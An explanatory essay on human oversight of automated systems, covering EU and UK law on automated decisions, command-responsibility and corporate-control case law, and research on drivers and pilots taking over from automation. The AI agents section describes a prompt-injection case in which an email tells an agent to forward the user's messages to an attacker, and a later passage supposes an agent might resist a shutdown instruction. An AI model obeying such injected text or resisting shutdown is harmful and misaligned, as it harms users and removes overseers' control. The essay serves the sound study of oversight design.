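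That last right is a form of standing readiness that relies on the affected person to report a problem. It can work well for a family whose refusal letter quotes an income they never earned, but it is not much use to someone whose letter gives no figures, or who is too ill or frightened to complain.

The EU's data protection regulators advise that human involvement removes a decision from Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. Otherwise, Jonas's reflexive clicks would be enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. By this test, even Mara's office probably makes solely automated decisions, because although she could stop any one of them, she doesn't consider most of them before they take effect.

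The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender had turned down a loan applicant with a poor score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though SCHUFA only supplied the number and the lender refused the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Otherwise, applicants could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency could deny having decided anything. The ruling makes it harder to satisfy Article 22 by putting a person at the end of a process whose result is already settled.

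The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar idea. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. But the Act allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can learn of them, comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention, with stricter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. The UK therefore defines human involvement more explicitly than Article 22 does, but less often requires it before a decision takes effect.

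### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires readiness to step in, since an overseer could have all the abilities it lists without ever looking at a given case. Makers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much, decide not to use it in a particular situation, override its output, and stop it.

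The article makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

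The word "separately" matters a great deal. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and accepts it, both will confirm one in ten. For two people looking at the same blurred photograph, the rate will probably be somewhere in between.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including deciding eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

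### Mistaken assumptions on both sides

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight challenges assumptions behind both standards. Standing readiness often depends on the belief that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. The EDPS points out that a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody has built a way for it to defer. It may also be running in conditions its designers never considered. As a better design, the paper describes a welfare system that alerts an operator when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. In Mara's office, that check might have flagged the family with the stranger's income.

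Requiring a person to judge each case assumes that automation does not influence that person's judgment. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists judged every case, as the stricter standard requires, but their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

In the paper, the EDPS also rejects the idea that a decision stops being automated because a person supervises it. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, it advises organisations to treat the system as if it were acting by itself and to apply effective oversight. This is close to the court's reasoning about SCHUFA. The EDPS also does not accept that a person and a machine together always do better than either would alone, since they may combine human slowness with the inflexibility of software.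 It warns against taking an operator's authority for granted, which matters whether the operator must judge each case or only be ready to step in. If Jonas's office moved him from standing readiness to judging each decision without giving him any real power to say no, it would add to his work but not to his control.

### AI agents

Companies that build AI agents have a practical reason to prefer readiness to step in, because a single task may involve dozens of actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* observes that users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent instead presents its whole plan first. The user can edit and approve the plan, and can still interrupt at any point while the agent carries it out. Anthropic says users tend to care most about the overall strategy, which Plan Mode lets them judge directly. Like Roorda's arrangement,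 Plan Mode involves a careful decision at the start and less control over each step.

It also has the same weakness, since things can change after approval. One of Anthropic's examples is an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email with instructions to forward the user's last ten messages to an attacker. A user who approved the search would not have approved that. If the agent complied, the messages could be sent before the user read the line reporting it, and stopping the agent wouldn't bring them back. Monitoring is even harder when an agent hands parts of its work to other agents running in parallel, because the user no longer has a single sequence of actions to follow.

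Anthropic trains its models to pause when they are unsure and builds several layers of defence against such attacks, but acknowledges that these are no guarantee. Its products also let users mix the two standards. A user can let the agent read a calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation. That seems the right way to meet the objection. If only actions that are hard to undo need approval, users will get fewer requests and may actually read them.

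### When each standard fits

The choice depends on how many decisions there are, how much time a person has to step in, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and how good the alarms are. Suppose Mara's office decides 2,000 claims a day and gets ten of them wrong, and judging a file properly takes five minutes. Judging every claim would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff.

Now suppose an alarm flags eight of the ten wrong claims and 2% of the correct ones. Mara would have 48 files to read, which would take her four hours. Even if she judged them all correctly, two wrong decisions a day would still get through. The 21 readers would do better than Mara only if they caught more than eight of the ten. They might not, since only about one in every 200 files they read would be wrong.

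This result depends heavily on the alarm's accuracy. If the alarm flagged 10% of the correct claims instead of 2%, Mara would face 207 files a day, or more than 17 hours of reading, and only one in 26 would be wrong. She would have to skim, and standing readiness would become a hurried version of judging each case. If it missed most of the wrong claims, she wouldn't see them, however carefully she read the flagged files.

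Standing readiness also requires enough time for the operator to notice the alarm, understand it and act before the harm is done. If that takes Mara two minutes, she can't prevent anything that happens in one. But the office can often create more time, for example by sending each day's letters the next morning. Similarly, the designer of an agent could have it move files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. A delay like this may protect people better than a faster operator would.

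Whether two missed errors a day are acceptable depends on what happens to the people affected. The office can recover a mistaken payment or write it off, but a family wrongly refused may lose their home before an appeal succeeds. The office can therefore review refusals more closely than payments. If 100 of the 2,000 claims end in refusal, one person could read every refusal in a little over eight hours while Mara monitored the payments with the help of the alarm. Reading every refusal makes sense here because there are few of them, they can wait until the next day, and a mistake may be irreversible.

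Some decisions leave no time for a person to judge each case or to step in. A ship's crew under missile attack can't deliberate about each incoming object, and the defensive gun may fire before a supervisor can react. People then have to use their judgment beforehand to set limits, such as what the gun may fire at, where, and for how long. Those limits can be strict enough when only a missile is likely to match the target profile. If civilians might also match the profile, and nobody could step in before the gun fired, neither standard would make the gun safe to switch on.

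## How do courts decide that someone had control they never used?

If a family lost its home because of a wrong refusal, a court might have to decide whether Mara had control over software that she never stopped. Judges have faced similar questions about military commanders, parent companies and firms that use other firms' workers, and have reached different answers. A commander can go to prison for failing to use a power he had. A parent company has to pay for its subsidiary's part in a cartel only if it used its power over the subsidiary, but EU courts presume that a parent that owns all the shares did so. Under the current US rule on joint employers, a firm's unused power over workers does very little by itself to prove that the firm is a joint employer.

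### Two men at the Čelebići camp

Command responsibility is the rule that superiors can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. A leading case concerns the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, where guards abused detainees in 1992. The statute of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) made a superior liable if he knew or had reason to know of such crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. In its appeal judgment, the ICTY (2001) held that this applies only to a superior who had effective control, meaning the "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct", when he failed to act.

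Zdravko Mucić argued that no document had ever appointed him commander of the camp. The judges looked at what he did in the camp. He sorted detainees for release or further detention, arranged transfers and controlled the guards. His own lawyers said that discipline was far greater when he was in the camp, and that offenders tried to hide their offences from him. This is good evidence of power, because guards have little reason to hide a beating from someone who can't do anything about it. Mucić also argued that his kindnesses to detainees showed compassion and strength of character, not authority. The judges replied that he could not have done these things without power, whatever his motive.

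Hazim Delić had the title of deputy commander, and the guards feared him. He organised the camp's daily activities, and one guard testified that he carried out all of Delić's orders, though the trial judges did not find that guard credible. The tribunal concluded that Delić had influence, but that prosecutors had not proved he could prevent or punish the guards' crimes. It therefore acquitted him of responsibility for those crimes as a superior, but convicted him of crimes he took part in himself.

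Prosecutors argued that substantial influence should be enough, but the appeal judges disagreed. They imagined two guards of equal rank, one of whom could stop the other by physical strength or force of personality. In their view, the law did not make the stronger guard responsible as a superior. Effective control therefore requires a senior position, formal or informal, as well as the practical ability to stop people.

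### From obeyed orders to unused powers

A court may presume that a superior with the legal power to command also had effective control, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors must still prove control beyond reasonable doubt, according to a ruling in the IRMCT's *Presumption of effective control*.

The IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control* notes that judges have no definitive list of other signs to look for. The Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, quotes a judgment that mentions how the superior got the position, whether he could issue orders and enforce discipline, and whether he had the people and equipment he needed. The judgment also mentions whether he could order combat or move units to a different command, and whether people followed his orders. Judges have also considered disobedience and indiscipline.

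Obedience to other orders makes an unused power much easier to prove, because a commander who has never punished a looter has probably given many other orders. If his troops marched, dug in and withdrew when he told them to, they would probably also have stopped looting if he had ordered it. The inference can fail, since soldiers who will advance on command may not give up what they have stolen. It is strongest when they have obeyed an order as unwelcome to them as an order to stop looting would have been.

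### What a superior has to know

The Čelebići judges interpreted "reason to know" of crimes to mean that a superior had information that should have made him look further, even if he had not read it. For example, a commander might have reason to know if he had received reports that some of his soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission. But the judges found that the law that applied in 1992 imposed no general duty to find out what subordinates were doing. A superior who failed to set up a monitoring system might face military discipline without being guilty of a crime.

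By analogy, Jonas would have reason to know of a wrong refusal if an unread warning was on his screen, but he might not if the office had never bought software that gives warnings. This standard may be a fair limit on criminal punishment, but an office that used it to judge its safeguards would look better the less it monitored. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter with military commanders, who are liable if they "should have known".

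### A commander in another country

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the Mouvement de libération du Congo, a Congolese armed group that sent troops into the Central African Republic in October 2002. A trial court convicted him of murder, rape and pillage that his troops committed there. It found that he had ultimate disciplinary authority over them, controlled the group's money and eventually ordered the troops home. In June 2018, the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

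The ICC (2018) majority acquitted Bemba because it found that the trial judges had misjudged whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures. It had "concerns" about the finding that he had effective control but left that question undecided, so the acquittal did not establish that he lacked it. A commander need not do everything conceivable, and may weigh the harm to his military operations. Judges must identify the specific steps that a diligent commander would have taken at the time, rather than list in hindsight what he might have done.

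The majority also held that the trial judges had paid too little attention to Bemba's distance from his troops. His investigators faced practical difficulties in a foreign country and worked with local people who knew the language and the area. To blame him for a poor inquiry, judges would have to show that its faults were serious, that he knew of them, and that he had both the practical ability and the authority to correct them.

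Critics thought this too lenient. An expert writing in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* said the majority had set the bar for commanders "quite low". Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that general distinctions based on location could let distant commanders shirk their duties.

Distance weakens some powers more than others. It made investigating crimes harder for Bemba, but he could still withdraw the troops, and did so in March 2003. The trial judges found that he had first considered this the previous November. The majority on appeal criticised them for dwelling on his motives for withdrawing, but its reasons do not settle whether he should have done so sooner. Similarly, someone supervising driverless cars from another city may be unable to find out why a car is behaving strangely, but that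 does not excuse failing to stop it if the stop command works.

### Owning the whole company

The European Commission can fine a parent company for a cartel in which only its subsidiary took part. The parent must have been able to exercise decisive influence over the subsidiary, and the Commission "must also check whether that influence was actually exercised", according to a case summary on vLex, a legal database. A parent that could have stopped the cartel but left its subsidiary entirely alone would therefore escape the fine. Commanders face almost the opposite rule, under which they are guilty because they had power and didn't use it.

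In practice, courts usually infer influence mainly from ownership. In a case about Akzo Nobel, a chemicals group whose subsidiaries had joined a cartel, the European Court of Justice (2009) confirmed that the Commission may presume that a parent exercised decisive influence over a subsidiary if it owns 100% of it. European Sources Online notes that no further evidence is necessary. In a later case, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the presumption to parents that own "all or almost all" of a subsidiary's capital.

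A parent can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about its economic, legal and organisational links with the subsidiary. Akzo Nobel failed to do so. In another case, a subsidiary objected that it had not followed any policy laid down by its parent, Elf Aquitaine. According to the European Court of Justice, the lower EU court answered that a parent must produce evidence to overturn the presumption. This is difficult for a parent that did nothing, because one would also expect no written instructions if managers already knew what the owner wanted. A dissertation, *The Akzo presumption; rebuttable in theory, but conclusive in practice* (2018), says the most controversial aspect of the presumption is whether anyone can rebut it in practice.

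The presumption is still a reasonable starting point. A parent company that is the sole owner of a subsidiary can normally replace its managers and has a financial interest in what they do, so it would be surprising if the parent had no influence. The parent also has the records, while the Commission has to investigate from outside.

### A right to direct workers

Suppose a warehouse company hires its packers through an agency. The contract lets the company set their pay, but the company has always left this to the agency. If US labour law treats the company as a joint employer, the packers' union may be able to bargain with both the company and the agency.

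The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which administers this law, has changed its position on such cases. It took a broad view of joint employment in its 2015 Browning-Ferris decision, narrowed the test in 2020, and tried to broaden it again in 2023. A federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule before it took effect because the court thought it conflicted with the common-law meaning of "employee" (Littler, *NLRB Reinstates 2020 Joint Employer Standard*). The Board put the 2020 text back in its regulations on 27 February 2026. In March 2026, James and Blakely's *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action* reported that a union was challenging the 2020 rule in a federal appeals court.

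Under the NLRB's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026), a firm must "possess and exercise" substantial direct control over at least one essential matter, such as pay, hours or discipline, to count as a joint employer. A contractual right that the firm has never used counts only if it reinforces evidence of direct control. Occasional use isn't enough, because substantial control must have a regular or continuous effect. Refusing to let an agency worker continue on the job doesn't count as direct control over dismissal if the agency decides whether to dismiss the worker.

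So the pay clause alone probably does not make the warehouse company a joint employer. The rule spares firms from negotiating over matters they have never touched, but it may miss anticipated reactions. If the agency keeps wages low because it expects the company to reject anything higher, the company has affected pay without ever using the clause. The union could offer this as evidence of indirect control, but indirect control also counts only as supplementary evidence. The Economic Policy Institute's *NLRB reinstates 2020 joint employer rule* argues that the rule will make it harder for workers to join unions and bargain.

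### What carries over to an operator

None of these rules was written for someone supervising software, but a court or regulator could borrow some of their reasoning. Mara's formal right to hold a refusal would justify at most the weak presumption that the Yugoslav tribunal allowed. The much stronger presumption about parent companies depends on powers and incentives that she doesn't have. She can't replace the developers, she earns nothing from better decisions, and her manager may resent every hold.

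That stronger presumption fits the benefit office better. The office chose the software, can change its settings or stop using it, and has the records of how it works. A regulator could reasonably presume that the office controls the software's decisions and require the office to produce evidence if it disagrees. The office shouldn't be able to meet that demand just by pointing to Mara.

Past obedience is weaker evidence of control over machines than over soldiers. Soldiers often follow an order because they accept the commander's authority, which also gives them a reason to follow the next one. That reasoning doesn't apply to a hold button. If it has stopped a hundred ordinary refusals, it will probably stop another, but it may still fail when the server does. An AI agent that follows routine instructions may likewise respond differently to an instruction to shut down. Evidence like that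 used against Mucić is also hard to find for software. Software with fixed rules makes the same decisions whether Mara is at her desk or on holiday, so a court can't infer from the lack of any difference whether she could stop it.

The tribunals' questions about practical means are the easiest to apply to Mara's case. A court can ask whether her button worked, whether she had the information and time to use it, and whether anyone could reverse her decision. Following the Bemba judgment would also help, because the court would have to say which refusal she should have held, when, and how. The American requirement of regular use fits her case worst. Someone may pull a train's emergency brake only once in ten years, which makes its use "sporadic" by design, but it would be absurd to conclude that the driver has no control over stopping the train.

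A safeguard needs someone who is both able and willing to act, but even the best of these tests, effective control, requires only the ability. It does not require willingness because command responsibility exists partly to punish superiors who could have acted and chose not to. If Jonas had a working button, enough time and a clear warning, a court applying this test might well find that he had control, even if he would have let every wrong refusal through.

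## Can people take over after long periods with nothing to do?

Mara may be able to stop a bad decision on her first day but not a year later, even if her button and job description haven't changed. She may no longer take in what is on her screen, or she may have forgotten how to work out a claim by hand. Or she may read everything but assume that the software has already dealt with whatever looks odd. Researchers have studied these problems (loss of attention, loss of skill and wrong expectations) mostly in drivers and pilots. A remedy for one may do nothing for another, so it matters which of them an operator has.

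### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that automation itself produces such problems goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks the engineers couldn't automate. Often the machine handles normal running and the operator takes over when something goes wrong, so the operator faces the rare, hard cases without the practice that the easy ones used to provide.

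Manual skills, such as timing and a feel for how much to adjust, fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching, an expert may handle the controls like a novice. The expert also takes over when the process is already misbehaving, which calls for more skill than usual.

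Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Operators also need a sense of what the process is currently doing. People who controlled plants manually might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get it, but someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time.

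Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can even hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too big to control.

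Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If so, a year without overrides is a reason to check whether the operator can still take over, even if it also suggests that the software works well. But Bainbridge reasoned from research on vigilance and skill, and did not measure how well people take over. Later researchers did, and their results support some parts of the argument better than others.

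### Losing attention

The less often a target appears, the more likely people are to miss it, even when they are actively searching for it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Mitroff and Biggs measured it in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using records from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in only 27% of cases. They spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the difference may be due to unfamiliarity, since players have few chances to learn what an ultra-rare item looks like.

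Detection depended on how often each kind of item appeared, which is a problem for anyone checking decisions. If one of the ten wrong claims among the office's 2,000 a day involves a stranger's income record, that error occurs in 0.05% of claims, well within the ultra-rare range. Someone who reads every file may become good at catching the common mistakes and still miss that one.

If an automated car needs no supervision until it asks for help, the driver can do something else in the meantime. In *Long automated driving phase affects take-over performance* (Bourrelly, Jacobé de Naurois and colleagues, 2019), 30 people watched films in a simulator while the car drove itself for ten minutes, then an hour, then another ten minutes. Each phase ended with a takeover request, a signal to take control. After the hour, drivers reacted more slowly, made sharper manoeuvres to avoid an obstacle and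 were drowsier than after a shorter phase. Because a short phase came both before and after the hour, the hour's length is a more likely explanation than tiredness building up over the whole session.

Portron, Perrotte and colleagues (2024), in *Getting back in the loop*, tested whether drivers' performance gets steadily worse the longer the car drives itself. They divided about 50 students into four groups, which watched a film during 5, 15, 45 or 60 minutes of automated driving. The car ahead then braked hard, and drivers had 8.3 seconds from the takeover request to avoid it. Each student did this twice, with a ten-minute break between runs.

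Drowsiness rose steadily with time, but the crash rate did not. The 45-minute group crashed most often, in 23% of first drives and 31% of second drives. The 60-minute group crashed in 8% and 15%, and the 15-minute group never crashed. Each group had only 12 or 13 people, so one crash changes a rate by about eight percentage points, and the order of the groups may be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the two shorter conditions and compared them with the two longer ones, drivers who avoided a crash took 3.35 seconds to take over after a shorter phase and 4.33 seconds after a longer one. That difference appeared only on the first drive.

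Portron and colleagues conclude that drivers adapted quickly, because on the second drive they braked less sharply and kept a larger margin. However, this comparison left out crashes, and the crash rate did not fall in any group. One practice run seems to have made successful takeovers smoother but not more common. Nobody crashed during the earlier training, when drivers had only 3 to 5 seconds to avoid an obstacle but the car had been driving itself for less than four minutes. The training obstacles were different, so this is only a hint that even a short spell as a passenger makes people worse at taking over.

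### Seeing the danger and expecting the car to act

The operator in the Tempe crash was looking down at her phone, but drivers can also crash while looking at the obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. They supervised a highly reliable system that controlled both speed and steering. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the system did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object.

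These drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues, who all worked for Volvo Cars, conclude that engagement depends partly on understanding that one needs to act, and not only on looking in the right direction.

Pipkorn's doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), analyses the same 76 drivers more closely. All but one looked surprised, so they had probably seen the object. Those who crashed reacted later at every stage, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed. In interviews, drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object, while those who avoided it said they had been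 unsure or had not expected this. The drivers may have partly reconstructed these expectations afterwards, but their explanation fits the camera recordings.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not change when they started steering. It might still help if the car began to drift out of its lane, because the driver could feel the movement. When the danger is an object ahead, a hand on the wheel shows that the driver could steer, but not that they would recognise the need to. Similarly, Mara could have her cursor on the hold button and the stranger's income record in front of her, and still let the refusal go through because she assumed the software had checked it.

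### When the car asks for help

The outcome was completely different when drivers received a request to take over. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) used the same scenario with a stationary balloon car, but its 33 drivers used a system that needed no supervision. They could read or use a phone for half an hour while a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. A takeover request then came either 9 or 18 seconds before they would have reached the balloon car, which was clearly visible only for the last three seconds.

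None of the 33 participants crashed. At the rate in the earlier experiments, about nine would have, although some of the earlier drivers had encountered a garbage bag instead of a car. People who had been free to ignore the road therefore did better than people who had been watching it.

The request gave drivers time to put down what they were doing, told them that driving was now their job, and required them to switch off the automation before the balloon car came into view. The experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. Another 15 drivers, who used cruise control to manage their speed but steered themselves, also avoided the balloon car, without any warning. At the earlier crash rate, about four of them would have hit it. So doing part of the driving throughout may also keep drivers from believing that the car will handle everything.

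Simulator experiments had suggested that people drive markedly worse just after automation ends, but Pipkorn's thesis could not confirm such severe effects. In one of its experiments, *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), 17 drivers played a game on a tablet during automated phases of 4.5 and 14 minutes, then took over and steered through a line of traffic cones. None crashed, and they began steering at about the same time as in manual driving or earlier, though with slightly higher speeds and accelerations. This does not contradict what happened after an hour in Bourrelly's simulator, because these drivers had practised on the cones and their automated phases were much shorter. The drivers in both track experiments were Volvo employees, though none worked on automated driving.

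Pipkorn concludes that assisted driving, which a person must supervise, and automated driving, which a person may ignore until called, need separate designs. A driver supervising a nearly perfect assistant may crash because they get no signal to act, while a driver doing something else entirely can take over again if the request is clear and early. This qualifies Bainbridge's argument, because long inactivity did not by itself make these drivers incapable. A driver's record with one system is therefore poor evidence of how they would do with the other.

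### How much time people need

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. An earlier analysis it cites found that average takeover times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Age, traffic, urgency and what else the driver is doing can affect takeover time. Most people respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer, so a car that allows just enough time for the average driver will not give slower drivers enough.

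Researchers have suggested giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds' warning, depending on the situation. Liang and colleagues calculate that these suggestions leave drivers an average of 6 seconds after taking control, more than twice the time it takes them to take over. They propose that cars predict how long a particular driver will need and add a buffer. More warning helps only up to a point, because a driver who sees no reason for a very early request may treat it as a false alarm.

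Drivers can also take control before they are ready to drive. Pipkorn tested 30 people on public roads, and all of them switched off the automation within 10 seconds of each request. Most of the time, they first looked at the instrument panel, where the request appeared, and a few switched the automation off without looking at the road at all. For up to 15 seconds after the request, drivers paid less attention to the road than they did when driving manually. These would all look like quick, successful takeovers in a log that recorded only the button press.

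A system can't alert the driver to a danger it has failed to detect, and engineers call this a silent failure. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers on six silent failures in a simulator, such as a pedestrian the car had missed. Some drivers saw coloured boxes projected onto the view ahead, marking what the car had detected. Others saw its planned path, both displays, or neither. A driver could notice that a pedestrian had no box, or that the planned path ran through them. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and that awareness seemed to improve their takeovers. Showing the planned path increased trust most. More trust is not obviously a benefit, since only high-trust drivers had crashed on Volvo's track.

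Evidence now also comes from ordinary traffic. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers taking over from systems they were supposed to supervise. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Time-to-collision is how long the two vehicles would take to meet at their current speeds. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before.

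This does not show that drivers made matters worse, because they often take over when a gap is already closing, and braking takes a moment to have an effect. Nobody knows what the automation would have done if they had left it on. The clips do show that the danger may peak after a person intervenes, so an operator who waits until the last moment acts too late. Every clip begins with someone who noticed a reason to take over, so the collection can't show how many drivers should have taken over but didn't.

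### What pilots forget

Airline pilots train far more than drivers, and they too spend most of a flight supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation to see which skills the pilots had kept.

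The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls mostly well, even though few regularly practised without any automatic guidance. They had the most trouble with speed during the busiest phase, when they had to break off a landing and climb away. They did much worse on thinking tasks. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them still practised, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Most could still operate the older equipment, but they made errors because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

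A 1971 experiment had found the same split in pilots who had not flown for four months. They largely kept their well-learned physical skills, but their memory for procedures faded. Bainbridge's claim that unused physical skills deteriorate therefore seems too strong for people who once learned them thoroughly, but the evidence supports her concern about knowledge.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that normally warns of instrument failures and introduced faults without telling the pilots. All 16 pilots remarked on it when the altimeter in front of them went wrong, but they often did not handle the fault correctly after noticing it. Only 69% checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 75% followed the faulty one until they had strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

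In the hardest test, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until a warning went off because the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Most then correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

Attention may help explain which pilots had kept their skills. About every two minutes, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Perhaps pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep rehearsing the task in their heads, and those who don't gradually forget it. Or less able pilots may find it harder to concentrate. The experiment had 16 participants and no record of their earlier performance,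 so it can't distinguish between these explanations or measure how much skill the pilots had lost to automation.

### Air France 447

Five years earlier, on 1 June 2009, a crew had faced a similar failure in the air. Two copilots were at the controls of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the captain had left the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. According to the French investigators' final report, as quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the pilots then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

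The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft stalled. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that the pilots never referred to it. No instrument directly showed them the angle at which the wings met the air. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that the aircraft fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

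The pilots mishandled the aircraft, but they also apparently failed to understand what was happening to it, so the crash doesn't isolate the effect of forgotten flying skills. According to Flying's *The Final Chapter*, the investigators linked almost all of the events behind the crash to crew training and expectations. There is no way to test whether a crew that had spent more time flying by hand would have done better.

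The crash shows the limits of the encouraging results with takeover requests, because people who are warned that they have to act may still not know what to do. The pilots knew at once that the autopilot was off, just as the drivers on the test track knew that they now had control of the car. But the drivers had several seconds before the danger appeared, and then they only had to see a car and avoid it. The copilots took over an aircraft that was already in trouble, and the fault that disconnected the autopilot had also corrupted the readings they needed to understand what was happening.

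### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedies have the weakest record. Explaining the system's limits and requiring hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes among the Volvo drivers, though reminders did keep their eyes on the road. The evidence for an early, specific request to take over is much better. In Mara's office, this would be an alert that identifies the refusal she should check and holds the letter until she has checked it. It would help whether her attention had drifted or she had assumed the software had already checked. It would not help with errors the software can't detect. For those, a display of the evidence behind each decision might work better, as the boxes did in the simulator.

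Shorter automated phases are less certain to help. Bourrelly and colleagues recommend them, but Portron and colleagues found no duration beyond which drivers reliably got worse. Bainbridge warns against making a machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

To restore a lost skill, practice has to match it. The pilots who said their airline's training sometimes included puzzling instrument readings did no better in the failure tests than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had earlier pointed out that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Operators should therefore learn general ways of working out what is wrong, as well as set responses to known faults. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the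 intelligence.

Bainbridge also suggests letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. Mara could decide a few claims each day before seeing the software's answer. Unlike practice at pressing the hold button, this would give her practice at comparing income records with files, which she would need to catch the stranger's record. There are good reasons for such a routine but little direct evidence, because none of these experiments tested one over months of real work.

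For some systems, no amount of training will make a person fast enough. Bainbridge advises having a process shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap, and relying on a person only if they can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening. Well-rehearsed responses can save some time in faster emergencies. If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process.

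## What happened when override mechanisms were first needed?

The pilots and drivers in these experiments faced staged emergencies, but many overrides get their first serious test in a real one. An inquiry then has to work out which part of the capacity to intervene was missing. Jonas lacked the will or attention to stop a bad refusal, whereas the people in six well-documented cases from stock trading, oil drilling, aviation, nuclear power and driverless taxis wanted to regain control. In five of those cases, they lacked working equipment, knowledge of how it behaved, or enough time.

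### Equipment that was already dead

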